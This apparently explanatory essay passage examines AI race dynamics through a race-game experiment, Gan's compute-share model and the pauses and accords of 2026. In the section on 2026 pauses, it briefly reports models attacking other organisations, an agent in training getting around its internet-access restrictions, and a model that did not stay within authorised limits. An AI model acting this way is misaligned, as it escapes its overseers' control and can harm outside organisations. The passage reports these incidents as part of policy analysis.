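*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played a race game. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which used language models as players in the same game, the player ahead at the end won a prize but could lose everything. The chance of losing everything rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

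The researchers predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns among the 338 participants, they found that the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis.

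A careful project that pulls ahead might therefore feel less pressure to take risks while putting more pressure on its rivals. The evidence is weak because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Players in the game also endangered only themselves when they took risks, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone.

### Joining a race and slowing down in one

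A project that enters a race to make it safer may speed it up. In Gan's scenario, a race between two laboratories takes about 28 months and has a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three laboratories, it takes 18 months and the risk is 75%. With four, it takes about 15 months and the risk is 81%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They also find that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching human-level AI to leave them worse off.

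These results mostly concern an entrant that behaves like everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve matters. Gan's scenario also shows what one of three laboratories could achieve by slowing down alone. The last column below follows from his formula for the contest.

| Share of compute each laboratory puts into capability research | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the first laboratory wins the prize |
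|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 10%, 46%, 46% | 68% | 19% |
| 0.06%, 35%, 35% | 57% | 1% |
| 0.06%, 0.06%, 0.06% | 6% | 33% |

In this scenario, one laboratory's restraint does some good because its rivals also slow down a little. But a laboratory that nearly stops achieves only about a quarter of the reduction that a shared limit would, and it gives up almost all chance of winning the prize. A company that depends on investors might not survive that choice.

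Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American attempt to get there first could therefore push China into racing, with no guarantee that America would win.

The case for racing is strongest for a careful project that already has a large lead and will use it to slow down. It is weakest for a new project joining several others that are close together, because its arrival is likely to shorten the race before it has gained a lead. A project already in the race also has to consider that if it left, many of its researchers and chips would probably go to its rivals. Gan's calculation does not include this effect.

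### The pauses and proposals of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Companies paused parts of their work that summer after their own models attacked other organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company stopped outside tests of its models' cyberattack skills and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

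In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters says in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

Both companies kept their places at the front after the August pauses. On 7 September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, with 53 points each. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. OpenAI's September pause cannot explain Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 a few days before the pause, and the leader had often changed in the past.

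The August pauses are a weak test of whether a project can hold back without falling behind, because they were short and partial, and the two leading companies slowed down at about the same time. The later pause and the shelved model are a better test, but any lost ground would appear only in the releases of the following months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a more systematic plan: outside evaluators inside the companies, then industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. This is some evidence that a careful company at the front can influence its rivals. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies.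 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

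In Gan's model, an agreement to spend a larger share of compute on safety research doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster. Even if every laboratory raised that share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, since they would also put more into capability research. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%.

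Gan expects a voluntary promise to go slowly to fail too, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. But his model assumes that laboratories choose their research shares once and cannot respond to a rival that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, so a voluntary slowdown can last if the danger is great enough and each company can see what the other is building. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn little from the audits.
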